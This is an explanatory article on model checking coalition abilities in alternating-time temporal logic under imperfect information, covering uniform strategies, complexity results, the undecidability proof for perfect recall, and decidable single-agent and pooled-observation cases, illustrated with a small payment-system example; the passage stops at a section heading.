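# Verifying what coalitions of agents can achieve under imperfect information: approximation by sub-models

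## Strategies, partial observation and memory in a game model

Model checking is a method of formal verification, the part of computer science that proves or refutes statements about what a system can do. An engineer supplies a finite model of the system and a formula expressing a requirement, and an algorithm checks whether the formula is true in the model. *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, by Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, traces the method to work on concurrent programs by Clarke, Emerson, Queille and Sifakis in the 1980s.

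The early logics treated a system as closed. A formula described either all of its possible runs or the existence of at least one. But in many systems several parties make choices, such as processes that share memory, robots that push the same carriage, or a voter and someone trying to coerce them. For such open systems, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a further kind of question, whether some of the parties can guarantee an outcome through their own choices, whatever the rest do.

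Applied to safety, the question is whether a group of agents can force a breach, given what each of them can see. If the agents see only part of the system and remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can answer this question for every finite model. *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) therefore answers it in part, by dividing the model into pieces that the agents observe fully. The value of such partial answers depends on exactly what "see", "remember" and "force" mean.

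### The game model

A game model, which the papers call a concurrent game structure with imperfect information (iCGS), has these components:

- a finite set Ag of agents and a finite set S of states, one of them the initial state;
- for each agent i and state s, a non-empty set d(i, s) of available actions;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one action per agent and returns the next state;
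- a labelling V, which assigns to each state the atoms (basic statements such as *unsafe*) that are true there;
- for each agent i, an equivalence relation ~i on the states, where s ~i t means that agent i cannot tell s from t.

All agents choose at the same time, and their joint choice determines the next state. Turn-taking is the special case in which every agent but one has a single action available. If states s and t look alike to agent i, the agent must have the same actions in both, d(i, s) = d(i, t), since otherwise it could tell them apart by its available actions. When no two states look alike to any agent, the model has perfect information.

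The running example is a small payment system with two agents, a payment agent and an opponent, and seven states. From the start state s0, the opponent submits a request of type A or type B, which leads to state A1 or B1. The request then moves to a release screen, from A1 to A2 or from B1 to B2, and neither agent has a choice in this step. On the release screen, the payment agent picks action L or action R. At A2, L leads to a state U where *unsafe* is true, and R leads to a harmless end state H. At B2, L leads to H and R leads to U. Once the system reaches U or H, it stays there.

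The release screen does not show the type of the request, so A2 and B2 look alike to the payment agent. The example has two versions, which differ only in whether the agent can tell A1 from B1. It can in version 1, perhaps because the request form displays the type, but not in version 2. The payment agent is the agent under suspicion, and the question is whether it can bring about an unsafe payment. "Opponent" is a technical term for everyone outside the group under suspicion, and the opponent may well be an ordinary customer.

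A model with seven states can be drawn by hand, but real models are too large for that. Alur and colleagues point out that the number of states is typically exponential in the size of the system's description. For example, ten yes/no variables give up to 1,024 states. Every complexity figure below is relative to the size of the written-out model, so a figure that looks small can still be large relative to the description.

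### Strategies, recall and outcomes

A strategy is a conditional plan. To state what an agent can base it on, one first has to extend "looks alike" from states to histories, which are finite sequences of states. Two histories h and h′ look alike to agent i when they have the same length and match step by step:

h ~i h′ if and only if |h| = |h′| and hₖ ~i h′ₖ for every position k.

A uniform strategy for agent i is a function σᵢ from histories to available actions such that h ~i h′ implies σᵢ(h) = σᵢ(h′). The agent takes the same action whenever it has made the same observations. This is a strategy with perfect recall, because the action can depend on the whole history. A memoryless strategy must also assign the same action to all histories that end in the same state. Together with uniformity, this means the action depends only on the agent's current observation. For example, A2 and B2 look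 alike as histories of length one, so they receive the same action, and every longer history that ends in A2 or B2 must receive that action too.

Because indistinguishable histories must have equal length, an agent with perfect recall in this sense always knows how many steps have passed, even if nothing it observes has changed.

Recall can let an agent work out the current state from what it saw earlier, as well as remember what it saw. In an example from Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, two robots push a carriage around a ring with three positions. The first robot cannot tell position 0 from position 2, so it recognises only position 1. The second cannot tell 0 from 1, so it recognises only position 2. Without memory, they have no strategy that brings the carriage to a chosen position and keeps it there. With recall, they have one. For three steps, one robot pushes while the other waits, which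 takes the carriage through both positions 1 and 2. Once a robot has seen the position it recognises, it can track the carriage by counting the moves made since. After the three steps, both robots know where the carriage is and can steer it from there.

A coalition Γ is the set of agents whose joint ability we want to verify. A joint strategy Σ for Γ contains one uniform strategy per member, which depends only on that member's own observations. If members can send one another messages, the model must represent each message as an action of the sender and a difference that the receiver can observe.

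The outcome set out(s, Σ) contains every infinite path from s that can occur when the members of Γ follow Σ and all other agents do anything available to them. If the payment agent always picks L, the outcome set from s0 has two paths, one through A1 and A2 to U and one through B1 and B2 to H. The opponents' choices need not be uniform, so partial observation weakens only the coalition. Its strategy has to succeed on every path, including those on which the opponents make the choice that hurts it most, even if they could not have known which choice that was.

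### ATL* and its special case CTL*

The logic ATL* (alternating-time temporal logic) combines strategies with statements about time. Its path formulas describe a single infinite path, with the operators X (in the next state), U (until), R (release), F (eventually) and G (always). Its state formulas consist of atoms, negated atoms, their combinations with "and" and "or", and two strategic operators in front of a path formula ψ:

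- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ is true at s when there is a joint uniform strategy Σ for Γ such that every path in out(s, Σ) satisfies ψ;
- Γψ is true at s when, for every joint uniform strategy Σ for Γ, at least one path in out(s, Σ) satisfies ψ.

The two operators are duals, so the negation of ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ is Γ¬ψ. The smaller logic ATL allows exactly one temporal operator directly after each strategic operator. For example, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F p is in ATL, but ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩FG p, which means that Γ can make p eventually hold forever, is only in ATL*.

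The extra expressive power is a separate reason an agent may need memory. Catta and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that has to drive from its ship to a rock, photograph it and return. The rover passes through the same position before and after taking the picture, and must do something different each time. A memoryless strategy allows only one action in each position, so the rover fails even though it observes its position perfectly. In version 1 of the payment system, by contrast, the goal is a single event, and the agent needs memory because the release screen hides what the request form showed.

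CTL*, an older logic of paths, has the quantifiers A ("on every path") and E ("on some path") instead of strategies. Both are extreme cases of ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩. If the coalition is empty, there is no plan to follow, so the outcome set contains every path from s and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means Aψ. If the coalition contains every agent, a joint strategy determines every choice, so the outcome set contains only one path and ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ψ means Eψ.

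*Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, by Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, equates E with ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ only for agents with perfect information and otherwise defines Eψ as ¬A¬ψ. The restriction is needed for memoryless agents, since a path may require different actions at states that look alike. Under imperfect information, the equation still holds if agents have perfect recall and success is measured from the actual state alone. For any path from s, each agent can play the path's next action after every history it cannot distinguish from a prefix of the path. Histories of different lengths never look alike, so these instructions cannot conflict, and the resulting strategies are uniform. Catta and colleagues work in this setting, so they can write E for ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ and pass formulas to a CTL* model checker.

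### The attack formula and what it leaves out

"The coalition can defeat the safety property" now has an exact form, the attack formula:

⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F *unsafe*

The attack formula is true when Γ has a joint uniform strategy that leads to an unsafe state on every path, whatever the other agents do. Its negation, ΓG ¬*unsafe*, means that every strategy of Γ leaves at least one path on which the system stays safe forever. This is a limited assurance, because all the other paths may lead to an unsafe state.

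The stronger assurance is that EF *unsafe*, "a breach can happen", is false. In that case no coalition can cause a breach, and there is no need to consider strategies. Alur and colleagues call what EF expresses "collaborative possibility" and what the attack formula expresses "adversarial possibility". EF *unsafe* is true if any combination of everyone's choices leads to a breach, even one that depends on luck or on parties who would never cooperate. It is true in both versions of the payment system, because the opponent may submit a type A request and the agent may pick L. It will often be true in systems whose agents have any real power, and the attack formula then separates breaches the coalition can guarantee from those that need luck or the help of others.

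An attack formula can be false even when the other agents cannot keep the system safe, that is, when ⟨⟨Ag∖Γ⟩⟩G ¬*unsafe* is also false. Alur and colleagues give an example in which two players each pick 1 or 2 at the same moment, and p becomes true if the numbers match. Neither player can force p or prevent it. Version 2 of the payment system is similar. The agent cannot guarantee a breach, as the truth values below confirm, and the opponent cannot guarantee safety, since either type of request leaves the agent an action that leads to U.

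Knowledge is a separate issue. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici list four meanings of "the coalition is able to do it". The release screen example shows how they differ. Suppose the system starts at A2 and the agent cannot distinguish this from a start at B2.

1. Some specification of behaviour leads to a breach, whether or not the agent could carry it out. This is true at A2.
2. Some uniform strategy leads to a breach from the actual state. This is true: "pick L" does.
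3. The agent knows that some such strategy exists. This is true as well, because L works at A2 and R works at B2.
4. There is a strategy that the agent knows to work. This is false. The strategy would have to succeed from both states, and neither L nor R does.

In the literature, sense 2 is called objective ability and sense 4 subjective ability. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, prefer subjective ability, with card games in mind. A bridge player wants a line of play that wins against every possible distribution of the hidden cards, since a plan that happens to suit the actual cards is no use to a player who cannot identify it. Catta and colleagues adopt objective ability, requiring only that some uniform strategy succeed from the actual state.

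Objective ability is the cautious choice for attack formulas. A strategy that works from every state the coalition considers possible also works from the actual one, so subjective ability implies objective ability, and a check for objective ability finds everything that a check for subjective ability would find. It also catches coalitions that have a working plan but cannot justify it, because someone else wrote the plan or because they found it by trial and error. However, it raises some false alarms in cases where the coalition would have to pick the right plan blindly. For a requirement about defenders, such as ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G ¬*unsafe*, subjective ability is the cautious choice, because objective ability can hold even when the controller has no way of finding the plan.

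If the coalition can identify the initial state, and the formula has no strategic operator inside another, the two notions agree. No other state looks like the payment system's start state s0, so the attack formula has the same truth value there under both. In version 2, the nested formula AXX⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X *unsafe* is true under the objective reading, because after two steps the system is at A2 or B2, and at each of them some action leads to U. The attack formula is still false at s0, because it requires one strategy, fixed in advance, that works for both states, while the nested formula allows a new choice of strategy at each state reached.

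### The payment example in four settings

Two distinctions, perfect or imperfect information and perfect recall or none, give four settings. With perfect information the agent may act on the true state, so the look-alike relations drop out. The attack formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F *unsafe*, evaluated at s0, has these truth values:

| Setting | Version 1: A1 and B1 distinguishable | Version 2: A1 and B1 look alike |
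|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, with or without recall | true | true |
| Imperfect information, perfect recall | true | false |
| Imperfect information, memoryless | false | false |

With perfect information, the winning strategy is to pick L at A2 and R at B2. This strategy needs no memory, and what the agent could see at A1 and B1 is irrelevant, so the two versions agree.

In version 1 with recall, the agent arrives at the release screen with one of two histories, s0 A1 A2 or s0 B1 B2. The last states look alike to the agent but the middle states do not, so it can tell the histories apart, and a uniform strategy may assign L to one and R to the other. Both outcome paths then reach U. The shell game in Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici has the same structure. A player sees which of two shells the ball goes under, the shells close, and the player wins by remembering which shell it was.

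Without memory, version 1 has only two relevantly different strategies. "Always L" fails on the path through B2, and "always R" fails on the path through A2. Since the opponent decides which path occurs, neither strategy guarantees a breach.

In version 2 the middle states also look alike. The histories s0 A1 A2 and s0 B1 B2 are now indistinguishable at every step, so uniformity requires the same action after both. The formula is therefore false with memory for the same reason as without it. An agent that always picks L still causes a breach every time a type A request arrives, but the model contains no probabilities, and the attack formula does not distinguish an agent that succeeds half the time from one that never succeeds.

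### What model checking costs in each setting

A fast algorithm can check ATL formulas under perfect information. In the payment system, it starts with the set of unsafe states, {U}, and repeatedly adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state into the set. The first round adds A2, where the coalition plays L, and B2, where it plays R. The second adds A1 and B1, and the third adds s0, because both of the opponent's choices now lead into the set. Once the set stops growing, it contains exactly the states where the attack formula is true. Alur and colleagues showed that the running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula.

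The same computation goes wrong under partial observation. The first round added A2 because of L and B2 because of R, but a uniform memoryless strategy cannot contain both. The algorithm works backwards one state at a time, so it cannot detect the conflict. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, a 2023 paper on a related family of logics, notes that this approach does not carry over to imperfect information.

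| Setting | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, memoryless | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect information, perfect recall | P-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Imperfect information, memoryless | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Imperfect information, perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |
| For comparison, no strategies (CTL and CTL*) | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

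P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, PSPACE the class of those solvable with polynomial memory, and 2EXPTIME the class of those solvable in doubly exponential time. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time using a solver for NP problems, such as propositional satisfiability.

When information is perfect, recall makes no difference to ATL, because a coalition that has a winning strategy also has a memoryless one. Recall does matter for ATL*, as the rover example showed. Model checking ATL* with recall takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, but for a fixed formula the time remains polynomial in the size of the model. The bound is also less of a concern for the attack formula, which is short and belongs to ATL.

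The memoryless settings go back to Schobbens (2004), who proposed agents with a given, limited memory in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* as a realistic compromise with reasonable complexity. In *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*, Jamroga and Dix withdrew their earlier claim about the exact complexity for ATL and confirmed that the problem is ∆P2-complete, as Schobbens had expected. The problem is decidable because a memoryless strategy assigns one action to each observation, so a finite model has only finitely many such strategies. An algorithm can fix one at a time and check the paths that remain. The number of strategies can still be very large. An agent with twenty distinguishable observations and two actions at each has over a million.

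A modeller can give agents some memory by storing past observations in the states. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to the ThreeBallot Voting* (2022) describes this for recall of a given depth, using extra variables. Version 1 of the payment system needs a single bit, which records the type the agent saw. If the agent can read this bit, it can tell A2 from B2, and a memoryless strategy suffices. The technique works when the modeller knows in advance how much memory the attack requires.

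*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) contains cases with incomplete information in which a coalition can reach its goal only with infinite memory. It also shows that model checking remains undecidable when agents are restricted to finite memory with no fixed bound. For perfect recall, Alur and colleagues had announced undecidability based on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave the first published proof. Undecidability arises when agents have to cooperate without seeing the same things, so this result does not apply to the payment system, whose coalition has one member. For single agents in turn-based models, Alur and colleagues proved the problem decidable in exponential time.

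## Why exact verification is undecidable

For over a decade, researchers relied on the undecidability of model checking with partial observation and perfect recall without a published proof. In a two-sentence argument based on a personal communication from Yannakakis, Alur and colleagues equated model checking ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F p with deciding the outcome of a multi-player game with incomplete information. Dima and Ţiplea, whose bibliography dates the communication to 1997, noted that many authors had since mentioned the result but none had proved it.

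The 2011 proof concerns a different formula, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G *ok*, which means that agents 1 and 2 can keep the condition *ok* true forever. The attack formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F *unsafe* has the form that Yannakakis considered, and its undecidability needs separate support. The 2011 proof is still worth examining first because it shows how a question about a small finite model can be undecidable.

### A tape spread across many plays

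The proof starts from the halting problem. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has finitely many internal states and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time on a tape with no right-hand end. A table δ governs each step. The entry δ(q, a) = (q′, a′, R) means that a machine in state q, reading symbol a, writes a′, changes to state q′ and moves the head one cell to the right. L in place of R means the head moves left. The machine halts if the table has no entry for the current state and symbol, or if the head would run off the left end. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no algorithm can tell for every machine whether it will ever halt.

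Dima and Ţiplea convert any Turing machine M into a game model with three agents. In the model's start state, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G *ok* is true exactly when M, started on an empty tape, never halts. An algorithm that could model check this formula would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The models can be small. Each has eight fixed states, plus one for each tape symbol and at most two for each pair of a machine state and a symbol, so a machine with five states and two symbols yields at most 30 game states.

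Each play of this game represents one place on an unlimited tape, and all the plays that agent 3, the opponent, could bring about together represent the whole tape. The model has only 30 states, so it cannot store the tape itself, and no single play contains it.

Agent 3's only choice is when to stop. If it stops at once, the play becomes the left border of the tape. Otherwise the play goes to a "new cell" state, the only state where the atom p₁ is true. If agent 3 stops there, the play becomes cell 1. If it continues, the play goes to a "new separator" state, the only state where p₂ is true. Stopping there makes the play separator 1, and continuing leads back to the "new cell" state, where stopping now makes the play cell 2. After n steps there are n + 1 possible plays, in the order border, cell 1, separator 1, cell 2, separator 2 and so on.

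Once a play represents a tape cell, it encodes the symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the internal state of M. Reading the cells in order at step 3, 5, 7 or any later odd step gives a complete configuration of M. The configurations are two steps apart because each machine step takes two steps of the game.

Agent 1 observes only whether p₁ is true, and agent 2 only whether p₂ is true. The plays for cell 1 and separator 1 both passed through the "new cell" state once, at the same step, so agent 1 cannot tell them apart. Separator 1 and cell 2 both passed through the "new separator" state once, so agent 2 cannot tell those apart. The border and cell 1 also look alike to agent 2, which saw p₂ in neither. The pattern continues along the whole tape:

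border ~₂ cell 1 ~₁ separator 1 ~₂ cell 2 ~₁ separator 2 ~₂ cell 3 …

A uniform strategy has to choose the same action for both plays in each link. In version 2 of the payment system, this requirement kept the agent from winning. Here it lets information pass from one play to the next.

The atom *ok* is true everywhere except in an error state, which the system enters whenever agents 1 and 2 choose a combination of actions that the construction does not permit. At step 2, the border play avoids the error state only if agent 2 plays a special start action. Agent 2 cannot distinguish the border from cell 1, so it plays the start action in cell 1 too. This first use of the wire places the head in cell 1, in the machine's initial state q₀.

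### One right move of the head

Suppose M's first transition is δ(q₀, blank) = (q₁, 1, R). M writes a 1 in cell 1, changes to state q₁ and moves to cell 2. In the game, the agents have an action for this move, which specifies the old state, the new state and the direction. The table below abbreviates this action as "move" and lists agent 1's action before agent 2's.

| Play | At step 3 | Actions | At step 4 | Actions | At step 5 |
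|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | border | idle, idle | border | idle, idle | border |
| Cell 1 | blank, head in q₀ | move, idle | 1 | idle, idle | 1 |
| Separator 1 | separator | move, idle | separator carrying the move | idle, move | separator |
| Cell 2 | "new cell" | idle, idle | blank | idle, move | blank, head in q₁ |
| Separator 2 | "new cell" | idle, idle | "new separator" | idle, idle | separator |
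| Cell 3 | "new cell" | idle, idle | "new separator" | idle, idle | "new cell" |

The last three plays are identical through step 3, and the last two are identical through step 4, because agent 3 has not stopped by then.

At step 3 the head is on cell 1. To avoid the error state there, agent 1 must play the move and agent 2 must idle, which replaces the blank with a 1. Agent 1 cannot distinguish cell 1 from separator 1, so it also plays the move in separator 1. That takes the separator into a state that records which move is in progress.

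At step 4, the separator avoids the error state only if agent 2 plays the same move, which returns the separator to normal. Agent 2 cannot distinguish separator 1 from cell 2, so it must also play the move in cell 2, where it places the head in state q₁. The cells now contain a 1, then a blank with the head on it in state q₁. This is the configuration M reaches after one step.

The agents swap roles on a left move. Agent 2 plays the move in the head's cell and in the separator to its left, and then agent 1 plays it in that separator and in the cell beyond. For this to work, two entries in the paper's transition list need correcting. The cell that the head enters must record the new machine state instead of the old one, and agent 2 must act in the head's cell on a left move instead of agent 1. The worked figures and the strategies defined later in the paper imply both corrections.

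The agents cannot add an extra head elsewhere on the tape. If agent 2 played a right move in a cell without a head nearby, it would have to play the same action in the separator to the left, which carries no move, and that play would end in the error state. The formula requires *ok* on every path, so one such play defeats the strategy.

Any strategy that keeps *ok* true must therefore reproduce M's computation exactly, configuration by configuration. If M halts because its table has no entry, no combination of actions in the head's cell is safe. If the head would run off the left end, agent 2 must also make the move in the border play, where only idling is safe. In both cases every strategy fails. If M never halts, the agents can reproduce its computation forever, and the formula is true.

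### What the proof depends on

The reduction needs two coalition members with different private observations. If the coalition had only one member, who saw what agent 1 sees, the chain would break into separate pairs, cell 1 with separator 1 and cell 2 with separator 2, and information could never leave a pair. If the two agents pooled their observations, they could identify every play, and there would be no links.

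Games of incomplete information are decidable if the team members can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. Reif and Peterson (1981) gave algorithms for such games in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*. They also reported that for any arrangement of viewing rights without such an order, some game with the same players and rights is undecidable. Diaconu and Dima (2011), in *Model-Checking Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge Is Undecidable*, restricted the strategies instead, requiring each coalition member to choose the same action in all states that form the coalition's common knowledge. The problem remained undecidable for synchronous agents with perfect recall.

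The opponent's branching is just as necessary, because the tape exists only as a set of alternative plays. If agent 3 joined the coalition, the formula would reduce to EG *ok*, which means that some path stays *ok* forever. This formula is true for every machine, because agent 3 can stop immediately and leave the play at the border.

Finally, the agents need unlimited memory. From the step count and the number of times p₁ has appeared, agent 1 can infer which cell and separator the play might be at. It then simulates M up to the current step and plays a move if the head's movement involves that place. Both the step count and the cell number grow without limit. If a strategy may depend only on the last m positions of a play, for some fixed m, the problem becomes decidable. Reif and Peterson proved this for games with finitely many positions.

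The strategies in the reduction are primitive recursive, which means that a program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Such a strategy succeeds if the machine never halts, and no strategy of any kind succeeds if it halts. The problem therefore remains undecidable even if the coalition may use only strategies that a computer can execute. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from the agents' imperfect information. They add that the construction also works for *de re* strategies, which correspond to subjective ability, so the problem is undecidable for both objective and subjective ability.

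### Undecidability for the attack formula

The negation of ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G *ok* means only that agents 1 and 2 have no strategy guaranteed to avoid the error state. It does not mean that any coalition can force that state, as an attack formula would, so the 2011 proof does not by itself cover goals of the form F.

Results on such goals are older than the logic ATL. Reif and Peterson distinguished two questions about a team. The "win outcome" is whether the team has a strategy that makes every play finite and winning. This is a reachability goal, like the attack formula. The "nonloss outcome" is whether the team can avoid losing, even if play never ends. This is an invariant, like G *ok*. They cited their 1979 work for a three-player game whose win outcome is undecidable even though its positions need only constant space.

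Reif and Peterson's result does not transfer directly to agents with perfect recall, as Catta and colleagues define it, because such agents always know how many steps have passed. Players in Reif and Peterson's games may lose count, since they notice a move only if they made it themselves or if something visible to them changed. Alur and colleagues describe both the 1979 result and a 1990 result by Pnueli and Rosner as concerning asynchronous games, where undecidability is easier to prove. Later authors distinguish less sharply between the two settings. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, study agents who can count steps, yet credit Peterson, Reif and Azhar with the proof for reachability goals.

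*Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) defines the Team DFA Game, which is played in rounds on a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states that changes state with every bit it receives. In each round, an opponent who knows the automaton's state enters two bits. The first team member sees only the first bit and replies with a bit, then the second member sees only the second bit and does the same. The team wins if the automaton reaches a designated winning state. Whether the team can force a win is undecidable.

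This is effectively an attack formula. The automaton's state, the turn and the pending bits make up a finite game model, the team is the coalition, and the winning states are the unsafe ones. Every player acts once per round, so everyone can count the rounds.

The lecture notes by Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, explain why the original version of this game, the Team Computation Game, is undecidable. The two team members must each dictate, one symbol at a time, the full record of a Turing machine's computation up to where it halts. The referee has a fixed amount of memory, too little to store a whole configuration, so it cannot check one member's record alone and compares the two members instead. Each member keeps two bookmarks in the record, A and B, and the opponent tells each one privately which bookmark to read from next. If both are reading the same passage,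 their symbols must match. If one is a configuration ahead, the referee checks that the later configuration follows from the earlier one. Neither member knows which test is under way, because neither sees the other's instructions. The only plan that passes every test is to recite the true computation, and this leads to a win exactly when the machine halts.

In Dima and Ţiplea's model, neither agent can observe *ok*, but the problem is no easier for a breach that everyone would notice at once. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) records undecidability for reachability goals with two players, and points out that the game can reveal the goal to the players when they reach it.

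Undecidability also arises in related fields. Distributed synthesis is the automatic construction of separate components that together satisfy a specification. A system has an information fork when two components each receive information from the environment that the other cannot obtain. According to *Distributed Synthesis* (2013), the problem is undecidable for systems with information forks even when the only temporal operators in the specifications are "next" and "eventually". Coulombe and Lynch applied their game to generalised versions of Team Fortress 2, Mario Kart and Super Smash Bros. Brawl, with maps of any size and any number of players. No algorithm can decide whether a team has a forced win in these games if teammates can communicate only through their actions in the game. They left open whether the result still holds if teammates may exchange a fixed number of bits. More recently,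 *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) also describes the general case as undecidable, with ordered observations as the well-known exception.

### Search by increasing horizon

Although exact verification is undecidable, a search will eventually find a coalition's strategy for forcing a breach if one exists. This is because, whenever the attack formula is true, the coalition can force an unsafe state within some fixed number of steps. No algorithm can confirm every case in which the coalition has no such strategy.

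To see why, take a winning strategy Σ and draw the tree of all plays that can occur under it, ending each branch at its first unsafe state. Every state has finitely many successors, so every node of the tree has finitely many children. Suppose the tree were infinite. By Kőnig's lemma, an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an infinite branch. That branch would be a play in out(s₀, Σ) that never reaches an unsafe state, which contradicts the assumption that Σ wins. The tree is therefore finite, and if k is the length of its longest branch, Σ forces a breach within k steps. In symbols:

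⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F *unsafe* is true if and only if, for some number k, Γ can force *unsafe* within k steps.

For any given k, the right-hand side is decidable. Only finitely many histories have at most k steps, so there are finitely many ways to assign actions to them uniformly, and an algorithm can try them all. Reif and Peterson solved games with a time limit this way, by checking every strategy against every play. Running the check for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a search by increasing horizon. It finds every attack that exists, and the coalition could carry out the strategy it returns.

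In version 1 of the payment system, the search succeeds at k = 3. With two distinguishable histories and two actions after each, the agent has four strategies, one of which forces a breach. In version 2, the agent has only one observable history and so two strategies, both of which fail. The search then continues with k = 4, k = 5 and so on without end. Every play has reached U or H by the third step, so continuing is pointless, but showing this requires an argument separate from the search.

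No procedure can confirm the absence of an attack in every model that has none. If one could, running it alongside the search for an attack would decide the attack formula, since one of the two would always stop, and this is impossible. For the same reason, there is no general way to compute when the search can safely stop. If one could compute from each model a number of steps within which any forced breach must occur, searching that far would decide the formula. So for every computable function of model size, there are models in which the coalition can force a breach but needs more steps than the function allows. In the dictation game, this happens because the team cannot win before it has recited the whole computation, and a small machine can run for a very long time before it halts.

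An unsuccessful search up to horizon k still shows that no strategy of the coalition guarantees a breach within k steps. For a system that always shuts down after k steps, this settles the attack formula. Demaine and Heroor note that bridge is a game of this kind, because play ends when the cards run out.

Verification can take a lot of computation even over a short horizon. Consider one agent with two possible observations and two actions at each step, starting from a known state. Over ten steps it can have 1,023 different observation histories, which gives 2¹⁰²³ strategies, or about 10³⁰⁸. Better algorithms avoid listing them all, but they can save only a limited amount of computation. Team games with a polynomial number of moves are complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. In a one-round example from the same lecture notes,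 an opponent assigns values to two groups of yes/no variables, and each of two team members sees only one group before assigning values to its own variables. Deciding whether the team can always make a given formula true is already NEXPTIME-complete.

The asymmetry is reversed for invariants. If a coalition can keep *ok* true for k steps, for every k, then it can keep *ok* true forever. The proof applies Kőnig's lemma to the tree of partial strategies, where each strategy for k steps branches into its finitely many extensions to k + 1 steps. Searching over increasing k will therefore detect every coalition that cannot maintain the invariant, but no procedure can confirm every coalition that can. When several controllers with different observations have to keep a system safe, a search can show that they cannot guarantee safety, but we may be unable to prove that they can. Neither argument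 covers goals that combine reachability with an invariant, such as FG p.

Invariants and attacks also require different amounts of memory. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, credit Janin's *On the (High) Undecidability of Distributed Synthesis Problems* (2007) with the result that a team may have a winning strategy even though no finite-state device can implement one. This cannot happen with an attack formula, because a forced breach takes at most k steps and each member therefore needs to remember at most k observations. However, the verifier cannot determine from the model how large k has to be.

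A search that is allowed to run forever can find every attack, but a procedure that always stops and never gives a wrong verdict cannot, even if it may answer "undecided". If it reported every attack, any other answer would mean that there was none, so the procedure would decide the attack formula, which is impossible. For the same reason, it cannot recognise every model without an attack. The procedure of Catta and colleagues always stops, so if its verdicts are sound, it must leave undecided some models with an attack and some without one.

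## Cases that can be decided, and the bounds they give

The undecidability proofs rely on two coalition members who each observe something that the other cannot infer. If a system's design rules this out, checking the attack formula can become decidable. For other systems, a verifier can replace the coalition with a stronger or weaker one for which the question is solvable, and the answer gives an upper or lower bound on what the real coalition can achieve.

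### A single agent, or agents that pool their observations

When the coalition has one member, an algorithm can track what that agent knows. It keeps the set of states the system could be in, given the agent's actions and observations so far, if the play has not yet reached an unsafe state. The set starts as {s₀}. After each action, the algorithm computes all successors of the states in the set, keeps those that match the agent's new observation, and removes the unsafe ones. If the set is empty, every play consistent with the agent's observations has reached an unsafe state.

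This turns the question into a game with perfect information whose positions are sets of states. The agent picks an action, and the opponent picks which of the possible observations comes next. The agent can force a breach in the original model exactly when it can force the empty set in the new game. If the sets stayed non-empty forever, Kőnig's lemma would give a play that matches the observations and never becomes unsafe. The backward computation for games with perfect information therefore decides whether the agent can force a breach.

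In version 1 of the payment system, the set is {A1} or {B1} after one step and {A2} or {B2} after two. Action L empties {A2}, and R empties {B2}. In version 2, the set is {A1, B1} after one step and {A2, B2} after two. Either L or R can then change the set to {H}, where the system stays safe forever.

A model with m safe states has at most 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty sets of them, so the method takes exponential time. In general it cannot do much better, since *Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones* (Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) lists the single-agent problem as EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. The count also limits how far the search by increasing horizon needs to go. A winning strategy in the new game never needs to visit the same set twice, so a single agent that can force a breach can do so within 2ᵐ − 1 steps. The payment system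 has six safe states, which gives a bound of 63 steps.

Verification takes much less time if the agent can distinguish nearly all states. All states in a tracked set look alike to the agent, so if at most k states ever look alike, the new game is at most about 2ᵏ times as large as the model, and the running time is polynomial for fixed k. Limiting the number of different observations does not help in the same way. Jamroga and Knapik proved that the problem remains EXPTIME-complete even for agents with only two possible observations, because a sequence of two-valued signals can encode a richer observation.

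The same method works for a coalition whose members share every observation at once. Two histories look alike to the pooled coalition only if they look alike to every member:

h ~Γ h′ if and only if h ~i h′ for every i in Γ.

The coalition then behaves like one agent that chooses several actions at a time. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, describe model checking ATL for such "communicating coalitions" as decidable but nonelementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. That result is for the logic as a whole, but the attack formula has only one strategic operator, so a single exponential construction is enough.

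A real system meets this condition if, before each action, every member receives everything the others have observed, for example by reading a shared log at every step. Designers have little reason to let agents they distrust share information this way, since it makes the coalition more capable.

### Ordered observations

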